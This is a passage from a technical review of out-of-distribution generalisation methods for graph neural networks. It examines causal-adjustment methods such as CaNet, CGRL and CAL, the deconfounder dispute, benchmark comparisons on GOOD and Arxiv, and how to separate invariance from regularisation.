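$$\sum_e p(Y \mid G, \tilde{E} = e)\, p(e) = p(Y \mid G)$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary relation between ego-graph and label, including any confounding. In the example, suppose the estimator uses only the friends' ages, and assigns 70% of users with young friends and 30% of the others to the first pseudo-environment. Among users with young friends, 52% like basketball in each pseudo-environment, so the adjusted figure is still 52%. For the other users it is still 28%.

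The training objective has the same limitation. On the training distribution, no predictor that uses only the ego-graph and noise can have a lower expected loss than $p(Y \mid G)$. CaNet can reach this minimum with no penalty by making every branch predict $p(Y \mid G)$ and giving all branches equal probability. Therefore, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, ordinary training and CaNet have the same best predictor, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Any advantage of CaNet must come from how it learns from limited data.

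### The dispute over the deconfounder

Statisticians have argued about a similar idea. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Yixin Wang and David Blei considered outcomes with many causes, such as a film's revenue, which depends on the actors in its cast. Their method, the deconfounder, fits a model in which a hidden factor explains why certain causes occur together. It then adjusts for the inferred factor as a substitute for the unrecorded confounders.

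In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019), Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that a variable can explain the associations among the causes without controlling for the variables that confound their effects on the outcome. They added that much other work using hidden-variable models for causal inference has similar problems.

*Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Imai and Jiang, 2019) contains the closest parallel to the objection to CaNet. The deconfounder calculates its substitute confounder from the causes, so each combination of causes has only one possible value of the substitute. Positivity then fails, even if it holds for the true confounder. Imai and Jiang note that Wang and Blei added restrictions to deal with this, but consider them severe. They also describe Alexander D'Amour's result that different hidden-factor models can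 fit the same causes equally well and imply different effects. D'Amour also showed that even when only one model fits, the effects are generally not identified without assumptions about the form of the equations.

Wang and Blei (2019) replied, in a paper also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, that the deconfounder was never a black-box solution. Their identification results require the causes to determine the substitute confounder, which happens as the number of causes grows without limit while the confounder's dimension stays fixed. In *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), their critics then gave two simple cases in which the original argument fails. Wang and Blei responded with two new assumptions in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), and the critics agreed that under these assumptions the method controls for confounding.

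An ego-graph also has many features, which together might let CaNet identify the environment. In the earlier example of two campuses, the features of 16 friends identified the campus 98% of the time. But an ego-graph typical of one campus then hardly ever occurs on the other, so the data provide little evidence about how the same ego-graph would relate to the label there. CaNet also has no model of how the environment produces the ego-graph's features. It trains the estimator to help predict labels, so nothing in the method ensures that the pseudo-environments correspond to the confounder.

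One way to avoid this problem is to adjust for one observed part of the input when estimating the effect of another. *DeCaf* (Han, Rangwala and Ning, 2024) estimates the effect of a node's neighbourhood while adjusting for the node's own features, then does the reverse, and combines the two estimates. Positivity now requires that people with similar profiles have different kinds of friends, which researchers can partly check. However, Han and colleagues assume that the features and neighbourhood together reveal everything about the node that matters for the label. If the features and neighbourhood don't reveal the environment, it can still confound the estimates.

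### CaNet's results and other explanations for them

CaNet may still work well in practice. The most plausible reason is that its KL term is a useful regulariser, which helps prevent the network from fitting the training data too closely. The term keeps the network from depending on a single branch, and the random noise may make fragile patterns harder to learn. Wu and colleagues found that equal probabilities for $p_0$ worked better than a more complex choice, and they also attribute this to effective regularisation. If so, good results would support the design but would not show that confounding caused the original failure.

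Wu and colleagues tested CaNet on three citation networks with planted features. They used a randomly initialised GCN to turn each paper's label and a domain number from 1 to 6 into extra features, which they added to the real ones. They trained on domains 1 to 3 and used domains 4 to 6 as shifted test data. They also used Arxiv, a larger citation network, training on papers from 2005 to 2014 and testing on later ones. They chose each method's settings using only unshifted validation data.

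The table shows percentage accuracy on shifted data, averaged over five runs. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples and has no causal component. EERM ran out of memory on Arxiv.

| Method | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Arxiv 2018–2020, GCN | Arxiv 2018–2020, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3 | 91.1 | 74.9 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Mixup | 92.8 | 92.9 | 77.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
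| EERM | 83.0 | 91.8 | 74.8 | – | – |
| CaNet | 96.1 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 59.6 |

With a GCN on Cora, CaNet improves on ordinary training by 22 points. Mixup improves on it by 18 points, and replacing the GCN with a GAT improves on it by 17. Neither alternative explains CaNet's result on Citeseer, where CaNet adds 20 points and Mixup adds only 2.

These datasets have no backdoor path through the environment, so closing one can't explain the gains on planted features either. Every domain has the same labels, so the domain doesn't affect them. The label and the domain both affect the planted features, so the diagram is $Y \to X \leftarrow E$ instead of $X \leftarrow E \to Y$. The planted features still predict the label within each domain, so even a correct adjustment for the domain would not necessarily discard them.

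CaNet probably still uses the planted features. With a GCN, it also raised accuracy on unshifted data, from 94.8% to 97.9% on Cora and from 85.8% to 95.2% on Citeseer. The planted features are useful there, so a network that discarded them would be more likely to lose accuracy. If a single random network generated all six domains, as the paper's description suggests, part of the relation between planted features and labels may be the same in all of them, and CaNet may have learned that part.

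The architecture could also account for some of the improvement. CaNet has $K$ sets of weights in each layer and, unlike a plain GCN, separate weights for a node and its neighbours. Wu and colleagues varied $K$ from 2 to 7 and found little effect on Twitch, a set of social networks from different regions, and some effect on the later Arxiv papers. They didn't report results for $K = 1$, which would have shown how much the separate weights contribute.

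Arxiv provides better evidence that CaNet helps with distribution shift, because its shift comes from real changes over time and CaNet's advantage grows with the time gap. With a GCN, CaNet's gain over ordinary training is 1.5 points on unshifted papers, 2.7 on papers from 2014 to 2016, 3.4 on those from 2016 to 2018, and 10.4 on the latest. No competing method gained 1 point on the latest papers with either architecture. On Twitch, CaNet's gains with a GCN were only 1.0 to 1.4 points of ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

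Wu and colleagues also removed parts of CaNet and tested it again on Arxiv. Accuracy fell when they dropped the KL term, when they used the same pseudo-environment in every layer, and when they replaced the estimator with a plain average of the branches. A plain average makes the mixture independent of the ego-graph, which is what the KL term pushes towards. This last drop suggests that CaNet benefits from adapting its branches to each ego-graph, with the KL term limiting how much it adapts. This fits the regularisation account better than the causal one.

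### Intervening on the representation

CGRL, the 2026 method by Lu and colleagues, also mixes several branches, but it intervenes on the node's representation $Z$ instead of its ego-graph:

$$P(Y \mid do(Z)) = \mathbb{E}_{P(G)}\big[P(Y \mid Z, G)\big]$$

The data include the ego-graphs, so CGRL doesn't need to infer an environment. But the network computes $Z$ from $G$, so each ego-graph occurs with only one representation, apart from random noise during training, and positivity fails here too. The intervention is also hard to interpret, because changing the numbers inside a network can change its prediction but not the actual subject of a paper.

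CGRL's final prediction uses $Z$ alone, without the average over ego-graphs. Training combines the usual prediction loss with three other terms. One pulls representations of the same class together, much as CIA does, and another pushes different classes apart. The third, the reconstruction term, comes from the causal derivation, where it pushes the ego-graph to be independent of $Z$. Full independence would leave $Z$ with no information for predicting the label. In practice, the term compares two quantities that Lu and colleagues calculate from the network's own representations, so it acts more like a consistency check.

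The reconstruction term is nevertheless important for accuracy. With a GCN on the latest Arxiv papers, CGRL scored 59.5%, compared with 56.3% for CaNet. Without the term, CGRL scored 46.8%, close to the 45.8% of ordinary training. On Cora with planted features, removing the term reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 91.8%, while removing either of the two class terms reduced it by less than 3 points.

CGRL's gains were smaller on GOODCora, a version of Cora that groups papers by their words or number of neighbours instead of planting features. With a GCN, CGRL beat ordinary training by 3.8 to 5.3 points, while CaNet beat it by less than 2.

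### Adjusting for the rest of the graph

In graph classification, the part of the graph that doesn't determine the label can take the place of the environment. Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, give the example of molecules that cause mutations. Nitrogen dioxide groups are responsible, but most of the mutation-causing molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings. A network may use the rings as a shortcut. If $C$ is the causal part and $S$ the shortcut part, the adjusted prediction is

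$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\, P(s)$$

Their method, causal attention learning (CAL), approximates this in three steps:

1. Attention scores divide each node and edge between the two parts, for example 0.9 to the causal part and 0.1 to the shortcut part.
2. One classifier learns to predict the label from the causal part. Another learns to give every class the same probability when it sees the shortcut part.
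3. CAL combines the representation of each causal part with those of various shortcut parts, and trains the network to make the same prediction for every combination.

CAL combines representations because swapping pieces of actual molecules could break the rules of chemical bonding. Combining representations creates pairings of $C$ and $S$ that may be missing from the data, so CAL, unlike CaNet, has a way to address the positivity problem. But like DIR, CAL can preserve mistakes in its initial split between $C$ and $S$.

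The second classifier provides little protection because it can ignore its input and give every class the same probability, even if the shortcut part contains the real cause. LECI avoids this by training its second network to predict the label from the leftover part as well as it can. *Enhancing Out-of-distribution Generalization on Graphs via Causal Attention Learning* (2024) presents a later version of CAL that stores shortcut features in a memory bank for more varied combinations and makes the causal features within each class more consistent.

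Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, reject CAL's assumption that the shortcut part has no predictive power. A molecule's weight doesn't cause toxicity, for example, but it is strongly correlated with it. Their method predicts continuous quantities, such as solubility, and maximises

$$I(C; Y) - \alpha\, I(C; G) + \beta\, I(S; Y)$$

The first and last terms reward both parts for being informative about the label, and the middle term keeps the causal part from containing more of the graph than necessary. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance among the three terms.

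The method also adds a random graph's shortcut representation to another graph's causal representation. A contrastive loss then makes the result similar to the second graph's original representation and different from those of other graphs. Yin and colleagues call this an implicit form of backdoor adjustment, but the loss doesn't use the label, so there is no prediction to adjust. It trains the model to produce representations that change little when the shortcut part changes, which may be useful but doesn't estimate a causal effect.

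Yin and colleagues tested the method on GOOD-ZINC, a collection of molecules with known solubility. When the test molecules had new scaffolds, the average error was 0.105, 37% lower than the 0.166 from ordinary training. On unshifted molecules, the error was 57% lower, at 0.051 compared with 0.119. Much of the improvement is therefore probably unrelated to shifts. When the shift instead changed how scaffolds related to solubility, the error was 58% lower on shifted molecules and 44% lower on unshifted ones, which is more consistent with reduced reliance on a spurious correlation.

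The results were less clear on ten tests with chemical reactions. The method had the lowest error on shifted data in six of them. Ordinary training beat it in three, but by less than the variation between runs. DIR and CIGA, both designed for classification, had higher errors than ordinary training in all ten.

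## Do invariant node representations beat ordinary training?

CaNet and CGRL improved accuracy most on networks with planted features and much less on GOODCora. Such differences are common in node classification, where a method's gain depends heavily on which networks researchers use, how they divide the nodes and how they choose the method's settings.

### How GOOD divides a network

The GOOD benchmark has five node datasets. Besides Cora, Arxiv and Twitch, it includes WebKB, a network of university web pages, and CBAS, a small synthetic graph with coloured nodes. For each dataset, Gui and colleagues chose one or two features to define domains, such as a paper's year or its number of neighbours. They made a covariate split and a concept split for each feature.

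For a covariate split, Gui and colleagues sort the nodes by a feature and put different domains in the training, validation and test sets. In Arxiv's time split, for instance, the test papers come from years that are missing from the training data. The team tries to use features unrelated to the label, so the relation between inputs and labels should stay roughly the same.

In a concept split, every set contains the same domains, but the association between domain and label differs from set to set. Gui and colleagues can't alter a real network, so they create the association by choosing which examples to include. Suppose papers with few neighbours are equally likely to be about biology or physics. If the training set includes 90% of the biology papers and 10% of the physics papers in this group, 90% of its papers with few neighbours will be about biology, and the test set can reverse this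 association.

Concept splits contain a deliberate spurious correlation, while covariate splits mostly don't. A method that works by removing spurious correlations should help more on concept splits. However, Gui and colleagues keep the correlations similar across the training environments, because mixing very different ones would weaken the overall correlation. This makes the task hard for IRM and VREx, which rely on differences between training environments.

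Each split has two validation sets. One comes from the training distribution, and the other has domains or correlations that differ from those in both the training and test sets.

### The 2024 comparison

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with 14 other methods on all of these networks except Twitch. They chose settings using the shifted validation data and averaged three runs. The table shows percentage accuracy for a GAT on the covariate splits. EERM and CaNet ran out of memory on Arxiv.

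| Method | Arxiv, neighbours | Arxiv, time | Cora, neighbours | Cora, words | CBAS | WebKB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1 | 71.5 | 55.3 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 31.5 | 57.7 |
| IRM | 59.2 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 30.7 | 57.6 |
| VREx | 59.1 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 34.1 | 58.5 |
| Mixup | 59.3 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 63.3 | 20.4 | 56.2 |
| EERM | – | – | 46.6 | 62.6 | 60.5 | 33.3 | – |
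| CaNet | – | – | 55.4 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 23.8 | – |
| CIA | 59.3 | 71.7 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 69.1 | 36.2 | 59.7 |
| CIA-LRA | 59.4 | 71.8 | 58.0 | 68.6 | 75.2 | 38.6 | 61.9 |

CIA-LRA beats ordinary training by 4.2 points on average, but it gains only 0.3 points on each Arxiv split, compared with 10 on CBAS. CBAS and WebKB together account for two thirds of the average gain. Accuracy on WebKB varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points for ordinary training and about 15 for EERM and CaNet. With three runs per method, CIA-LRA's 7-point gain on WebKB could be due to chance.

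Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, left CBAS out of their own experiments because it has few nodes and features, and WebKB's covariate split because every model's results varied too much. On the four remaining covariate splits in the table, ordinary training averages 62.4%, VREx 62.5%, CIA 63.2%, Mixup 63.4% and CIA-LRA 64.4%. Mixup did slightly better than CIA, although it has no causal component and CIA had the true environment labels.

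The gains on Cora are much larger than the variation between runs. But each run retrains the network on the same graph, so this variation doesn't show how the results would differ on another citation network.

CIA-LRA's gains on Arxiv and Cora were not much larger under concept shift than under covariate shift. With a GAT, they averaged 2.7 points under concept shift and 2.0 under covariate shift. With a GCN, they averaged about 1.4 points under both. This suggests that much of the benefit doesn't come from removing the planted correlations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a covariate split of a real network can contain spurious correlations too. Wang and colleagues also expect CIA-LRA to help under covariate shift by reducing errors caused by changes in the mix of neighbours' labels.

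Wang and colleagues' tests of CIA-LRA's components also suggest a more general benefit. Over Cora's four splits, a GAT averaged 61.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 65.4% with CIA-LRA. Removing the second network that CIA-LRA uses to reduce the weight of some edges lowered accuracy to 63.4%, and removing the term that is supposed to identify spurious features lowered it to 63.2%.

In another test, they changed the method to align nodes more strongly when their shares of same-class neighbours differed. According to their theory, this should damage the causal features. Accuracy fell to 62.7%, still 1.5 points above ordinary training. Making representations within a class more alike may therefore help somewhat even when the method compares the wrong nodes.

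### Why EERM and CaNet did worse than expected

With a GAT, EERM scored 1 to 13 points below ordinary training on all four Cora splits. To save time and memory, Wang and colleagues used seven generated environments instead of ten, and one step of editor training instead of five. For the GCN, they took EERM's Cora scores from Gui and colleagues. These were 1 to 3 points below ordinary training on three splits and above it on the fourth.

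Replacing EERM's variance penalty with CIA improved its results, but they stayed below those of ordinary training. On Cora's two splits by number of neighbours, EERM with a GAT averaged 47.3%, the modified version 57.3%, and ordinary training 58.3%. On the two splits by words, EERM averaged 57.8%, the modified version 62.4%, and ordinary training 64.1%. EERM's edited graphs may explain the remaining gap, for instance because the editors removed causal edges.

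CaNet's large gains on planted features did not reappear on GOOD's version of Cora. Its accuracy ranged from 1.0 points below ordinary training to 0.1 above with a GAT, and from 0.1 below to 1.6 above with a GCN. Wang and colleagues don't list search ranges for CaNet, so poorly chosen settings could have lowered its accuracy. But CaNet's gains were similarly small in Lu and colleagues' tests.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

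Reported gains are larger for newer methods, mostly on other datasets. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, tested a method called GRM on six networks, following EERM's original experiments. GRM generates a new version of each ego-graph with adjustable edge weights, instead of selecting edges to keep. The table shows average scores for a GCN. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for ROC-AUC on Twitch and F1 on Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions.

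| Network | Source of the shift | Ordinary training | EERM | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Planted features | 68.2 | 70.5 | 81.2 |
| Photo | Planted features | 88.6 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| FB-100 | Separate networks | 52.8 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| Twitch | Separate networks | 52.2 | 54.1 | 56.7 |
| Elliptic | Change over time | 61.6 | 61.9 | 88.0 |
| Arxiv | Change over time | 44.8 | 47.8 | 53.6 |

EERM beats ordinary training on all six networks, but it usually did worse on GOOD. GRM's largest gain is 26 points, on Elliptic. On Twitch, GRM's ROC-AUC is close to the 50 expected from a random ranking, so even GRM learned little that transferred to other networks.

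GRM's gains don't clearly come from invariance. Its "invariance loss" pulls each node's representation towards the average representation of influential nodes nearby, which resembles extra averaging over neighbours. Because nearby nodes often share an environment, the loss could preserve information about it. GRM also adds random noise and two regularisation terms. Accuracy fell on all six networks when its developers removed the invariance loss, the noise or the regularisation.

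Accuracy fell sharply for every method, including GRM, when the share of spurious features planted in Cora rose from 0 to 0.1. As the share increased further, GRM remained more accurate than the other methods, but its accuracy continued to fall. GRM therefore reduced the harm from spurious features but did not eliminate it.

Results on the Arxiv citation network depend heavily on how its papers are split by time. On GOOD's time-based covariate split, ordinary training scored 71.5% and CIA-LRA added only 0.3 points. In GRM's experiments, which divide the papers by time differently, ordinary training averaged 44.8% and GRM added 8.8 points.

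In 2026, Zhang and Dai tested SCL-GNN on Cora and Pubmed with planted features, on Arxiv with a shift over time, and on Products, a network of products from an online shop. For Products, they trained on some of the best-selling 20% and tested on less popular items. Each dataset had two shifted test sets, and the table shows percentage accuracy on the one further from the training data, averaged over ten runs.

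| Method | Cora, GCN | Pubmed, GCN | Arxiv, GCN | Arxiv, GAT | Products, GCN | Products, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EERM | 81.1 | 74.4 | 48.4 | 49.7 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| CaNet | 93.9 | 88.5 | 56.1 | 54.6 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| SCL-GNN | 95.0 | 91.6 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 |

SCL-GNN did best throughout, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary training. Its lead over CaNet on Arxiv is 4.8 points with either architecture, although the paper's text gives improvements of 5.77 and 7.13. With a GCN, the lead grows from 1.2 points on unshifted papers to 3.1 on the nearer shifted set and 4.8 on the more distant one. This suggests that SCL-GNN helps specifically with the shift.

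The same method's score can differ between papers by as much as these gains. On the latest Arxiv papers, CaNet with a GAT scored 5 points lower in Zhang and Dai's experiments than in Wu and colleagues'. The two tests use different training and test years, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but SCL-GNN's lead may partly reflect CaNet's weaker results in Zhang and Dai's experiments.

It is also unclear whether SCL-GNN was trained on shifted data. Zhang and Dai describe fine-tuning it with shifted samples, but their loss formula leaves out the test nodes. If the training did use unlabelled shifted nodes, methods trained without them would be at a disadvantage.

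CGRL's gains on GOODCora with a GCN were larger than those of CIA-LRA, which ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points in the 2024 comparison. Nobody has published a comparison of GRM, SCL-GNN, CGRL and CIA-LRA with the same splits and tuning effort.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* that a limited set of discrete environments doesn't reflect continuous change, such as authors slowly moving between research fields. Their method instead learns a distribution of environments and draws many examples from it. This doesn't guarantee that future changes will resemble past ones.

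### Rankings change with the type of shift

A method that does well under one kind of shift may do badly under another. In 2023, *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* criticised GOOD's limited coverage of graph structure. The only structural property GOOD used for nodes was the number of neighbours, and only in some citation networks. The paper introduced splits based on graph structure that let researchers control the type of shift and the size of each part of the split.

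Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods under several kinds of shift in their GRL-Safety benchmark. The methods included GCNs, GATs and models pre-trained on other graphs, but none designed for invariance. In one test, the models trained on nodes with many neighbours and made predictions for nodes with few. GraphMAE, which pre-trains by reconstructing hidden features, lost the least accuracy, an average of 6.75 points over six datasets. In another test, they trained on Arxiv papers from 2010 or earlier and predicted the subjects of papers from 2017 or later. OFA, a pre-trained model, lost the least, at 9.6 points.

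The size of a drop in accuracy can be misleading, because a model that starts with low accuracy can't fall as far. On four other datasets without any shift, OFA averaged about 70% accuracy and a GAT about 75%. A method should therefore have high accuracy on the shifted data as well as a small drop.

Tests based on the number of neighbours also mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of nodes that have few neighbours. Even without a shift between training and test data, most methods in GRL-Safety were more accurate for the fifth of nodes with the most neighbours than for the fifth with the fewest. The difference was 14.6 points for one model on one dataset. Training on plenty of nodes with few neighbours would therefore not remove all of the loss in such a test.

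Having fewer neighbours may not explain the whole loss. When GRL-Safety deleted half the edges at random in four datasets, a GAT lost only 1.5 points on average. The comparison is imperfect because well-connected nodes still have many neighbours afterwards. Nodes with few neighbours may also differ in their features or in how often they belong to each class.

### Validation data and tuning

As with GALA, shifted validation data can give an invariance method an advantage by revealing which correlations are unstable. In an invented example, a weak penalty gives 90% accuracy on unshifted validation data and 65% on shifted validation data, while a strong penalty gives 85% and 75%. A researcher with only unshifted data would choose the weak penalty, but would choose the strong one if shifted data were available.

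CIA-LRA needs no environment labels during training, but Wang and colleagues used labelled, shifted data to choose its settings. These data were also available for selecting models from ordinary training, but ordinary training has no penalty to adjust. Guo and colleagues used unshifted validation data instead because they wanted to measure robustness to unexpected shifts. Zhang and Dai did the same for SCL-GNN, as Wu and colleagues had for CaNet. Unshifted data are the better choice if nobody will have labels from the new setting before using the model.

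The amount of tuning matters too. For CIA-LRA with a GAT, Wang and colleagues searched four penalty strengths and five distances for comparing nodes, or 20 combinations. They searched four penalty strengths each for IRM and VREx, while ordinary training had no penalty to tune. With a GCN, they also chose how to scale CIA-LRA's edge weights separately for different datasets.

By a rough calculation, extra tuning could explain some of CIA-LRA's 10-point gain on CBAS, but probably not all of it. The standard deviation between ordinary training runs on CBAS was 2.7 points, so an average of three runs would have a standard error of about 1.6. If 20 equally good settings varied by this amount, the best would score about 3 points above their average by luck. This luck would raise the test score only if validation and test scores rose and fell together.

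Research on images has had similar problems. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many methods designed to handle data from new environments and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did about as well. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

### Other ways to improve accuracy under shift

Changing the architecture can matter more than adding an invariance method. On CBAS's covariate split, ordinary training scored 65.2% with a GAT and 78.6% with a GCN. Adding CIA-LRA raised the GAT's score to 75.2%, still below the GCN's. On WebKB's covariate split, the GAT scored higher than the GCN, 31.5% to 16.1%.

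Guo and colleagues ran each model ten times and found that a GAT was more accurate under shift than a GCN on 10 of 11 GOOD splits, with a statistically significant difference on seven. They also found that separating message passing from the learned transformation of features helped, while adding a final linear layer tended to lower accuracy under shift. Their new architecture, DGAT, combines attention with this separation, and they report that it improved results with various training methods.

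However, attention may not reliably improve performance. In Wang and colleagues' results, which include nine of the same 11 splits, the GAT did better than the GCN on only five. Guo and colleagues explain the benefit of attention with the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping as little of the input as possible while retaining what matters for the task. But their proof applies to a related form of attention, and they only conjecture that the result extends to the GAT.

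Small changes to a representation can also cause errors without any spurious correlation. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied this in graph classification. They define the robust radius as the largest change to an input that never changes the prediction, and approximate it as

$$r(x) \approx \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|}$$

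where $g(x)$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin $g(x)$ is 2 and a small change can reduce it at a rate of 4 per unit, the radius is about 0.5. During training, the radius shrank, and test accuracy rose and then fell. Stopping at the right time could therefore improve accuracy under shift without any invariance penalty.

E2A generates representations for which the model's predictions are uncertain and trains the model to classify them correctly. It has no invariance penalty, but it beat ordinary training by up to 24.5 points on a synthetic dataset and 12.7 on a molecular one. It is unclear whether similar gains are possible in node classification.

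E2A's theoretical claim that a larger radius always means lower energy needs further assumptions. E2A measures uncertainty with the energy score $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{S_c(x)}$, where $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$. Adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5 but does not change any prediction, so the radius stays the same. E2A's results may still reflect useful regularisation.

Regularisation can also aim to weaken features related to the environment without removing them. In *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026) do this for whole graphs with a method called SCARCE. It learns to reconstruct graphs while making their environments harder to identify, and uses class labels only to train a final linear classifier. According to their analysis, the method shrinks the parts of the representation that distinguish environments.

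If SCARCE halves the size of a feature, the classifier needs twice the weight to use that feature to the same extent. A standard penalty on squared weights is then four times as large for that feature, which pushes the classifier towards other features. This discourages the use of features that differ between environments, whether spurious or causal. SCARCE is therefore a form of regularisation, although it can reduce reliance on spurious correlations in particular.

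### How to separate invariance from regularisation

An experiment could plant a spurious feature in a network and create three versions of the test data that differ only in how the feature correlates with the label. One version would keep the correlation from training, another would remove it, and the third would reverse it. The table gives invented accuracies for two methods that each beat ordinary training by 4 points when the correlation is absent.

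| Method | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 74% | 60% |
| Removes the spurious feature | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| General regularisation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

A test with only the middle column couldn't distinguish the two methods. In the full table, the first method no longer depends on the feature, while the second performs better in every column but remains just as sensitive to the feature. Real methods may both reduce dependence on the feature and improve performance overall.

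The experiment should also run each invariance method that uses environment labels with those labels shuffled. If CIA worked equally well with shuffled labels, its gain would come from making nodes of the same class more alike rather than from information about the environments. For a method without environment labels, such as CIA-LRA, researchers could shuffle the weights that determine which nodes it aligns.

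A fair comparison would give ordinary training the same architecture as the invariant method, including any extra network that weights the edges, and the same number of settings to try. These could include the strength of standard regularisation, whether to use Mixup and when to stop training. Researchers could choose settings once with unshifted validation data and once with shifted data, and report both results. Repeating the comparison on separately generated graphs would show whether the gains depend on one particular graph.

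A final test, deep feature reweighting, could show whether a network failed to learn the causal features or learned them but gave them too little weight. It freezes all of the trained network except the last layer, which it refits on data that balance the spurious feature across labels. Yao and colleagues tried this on GOOD-Motif under concept shift. Ordinary training eventually reached 73.0%, but refitting the last layer of the same network after only ten rounds of training gave 87.5%. The network had therefore already learned useful causal features, and much of the error came from how the last layer used them.

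Deep feature reweighting needs labelled data in which the spurious feature is known and balanced, so it wouldn't solve the problem on most real graphs. But researchers could use it on graphs with planted spurious features to test whether an invariance method makes a neural network learn more about the causes of a node's label, or only changes how the last layer uses the features that ordinary training already learns.

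## How high an invariant model can score

A method that beats ordinary training by a few points may have repaired most of the damage from a shift, or almost none of it. To tell which, researchers need to estimate the generalisation ceiling, the highest score a model could reach on the shifted data. One estimate is the score of an oracle, a reference model that faces no shift. Another, which can differ widely from the first, is the best score possible from the invariant part of the input alone.

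### The share of the gap that GALA closes

An oracle's score lets us calculate how much of the lost accuracy a method recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{ordinary training}}{\text{oracle} - \text{ordinary training}}$$

Chen and colleagues report all three scores for GALA on eight datasets besides their two-piece graphs. Six come from DrugOOD, a benchmark in which models predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins, measured as EC50 or Ki. The test molecules differ from the training molecules in scaffold, size or assay (the laboratory experiment that produced the measurement). In Graph-SST2, models classify the sentiment of sentences that have been turned into graphs. The last dataset contains images of coloured digits, each turned into a graph of small patches, with colour added deliberately as a spurious cue. The table shows ROC-AUC for the molecules and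 percentage accuracy for the other two datasets, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GALA | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, new assays | 76.4 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 14% |
| EC50, new scaffolds | 64.6 | 66.3 | 82.7 | 10% |
| EC50, new sizes | 61.6 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 12% |
| Ki, new assays | 74.6 | 77.9 | 91.1 | 20% |
| Ki, new scaffolds | 69.4 | 73.2 | 88.6 | 20% |
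| Ki, new sizes | 76.6 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 5% |
| Graph-SST2 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 91.4 | 21% |
| Coloured digits | 21.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 103% |

GALA closes the whole gap on the coloured digits but only 13% of it on average on the molecules. Its gains on EC50 with new assays and Ki with new sizes are smaller than the variation between runs.

DisC, which removes whatever a network learns first, beat ordinary training by 29 points on the coloured digits, where the network probably learns the colour first. But on the six molecular datasets it averaged 55.7, compared with 70.5 for ordinary training. The features a network learns first from molecules therefore seem to be mostly useful.

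As with the two-piece graphs, the validation data for the coloured digits contained a hint about which clue was unstable. Chen and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the validation and test data. The hint can't fully explain GALA's success, because CIGA had the same validation data and choice of penalty strengths but scored only 15.8%.

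### What the oracle has learned

Chen and colleagues don't say how they trained GALA's oracle. In the earlier experiments with CIGA, the oracle was trained in the ordinary way on randomly shuffled data, and the 67.8% that GALA's oracle scores on the coloured digits is consistent with that. An oracle trained on digits with the reversed colours could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests. In a shuffled pool of all the digits, the colour agrees with the label only 60% of the time, so the best rule is to follow the shape, which is right 75% of the time. The oracle probably scores below 75% because some digits are hard to recognise once they are graphs of patches.

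On synthetic graphs, the two estimates of the ceiling are nearly the same. In the two-piece graphs with an invariant strength of 0.8, the motif matches the label 87% of the time, and the oracle scored 84% to 85%. With a strength of 0.7, the motif matches 80% of the time, and the oracle scored 78%. The base is unrelated to the label in the test graphs, so no model can score higher there than the rate at which the motif matches the label.

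The two estimates can be much further apart for molecules. Shuffling puts molecules with the same scaffold in both the training and test data, so the oracle can learn how each chemical family behaves. A model trained without a family lacks this information, however well it separates functional groups from scaffolds. Shuffling also changes which molecules are in the test set, and the new ones may be easier to predict.

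The 18-point gap on EC50 with new scaffolds therefore doesn't measure the harm from spurious correlations. GALA's 10% of that gap might be a larger share of what any invariance method could recover, but we can't calculate that share without knowing which parts of these molecules determine binding.

An oracle that receives only the causal part of each graph would give a more relevant upper limit on the score. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only the true causal parts in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference*, and compared its features with those that existing methods extract from whole graphs. The features differed substantially, so the existing methods had not isolated the causal part.

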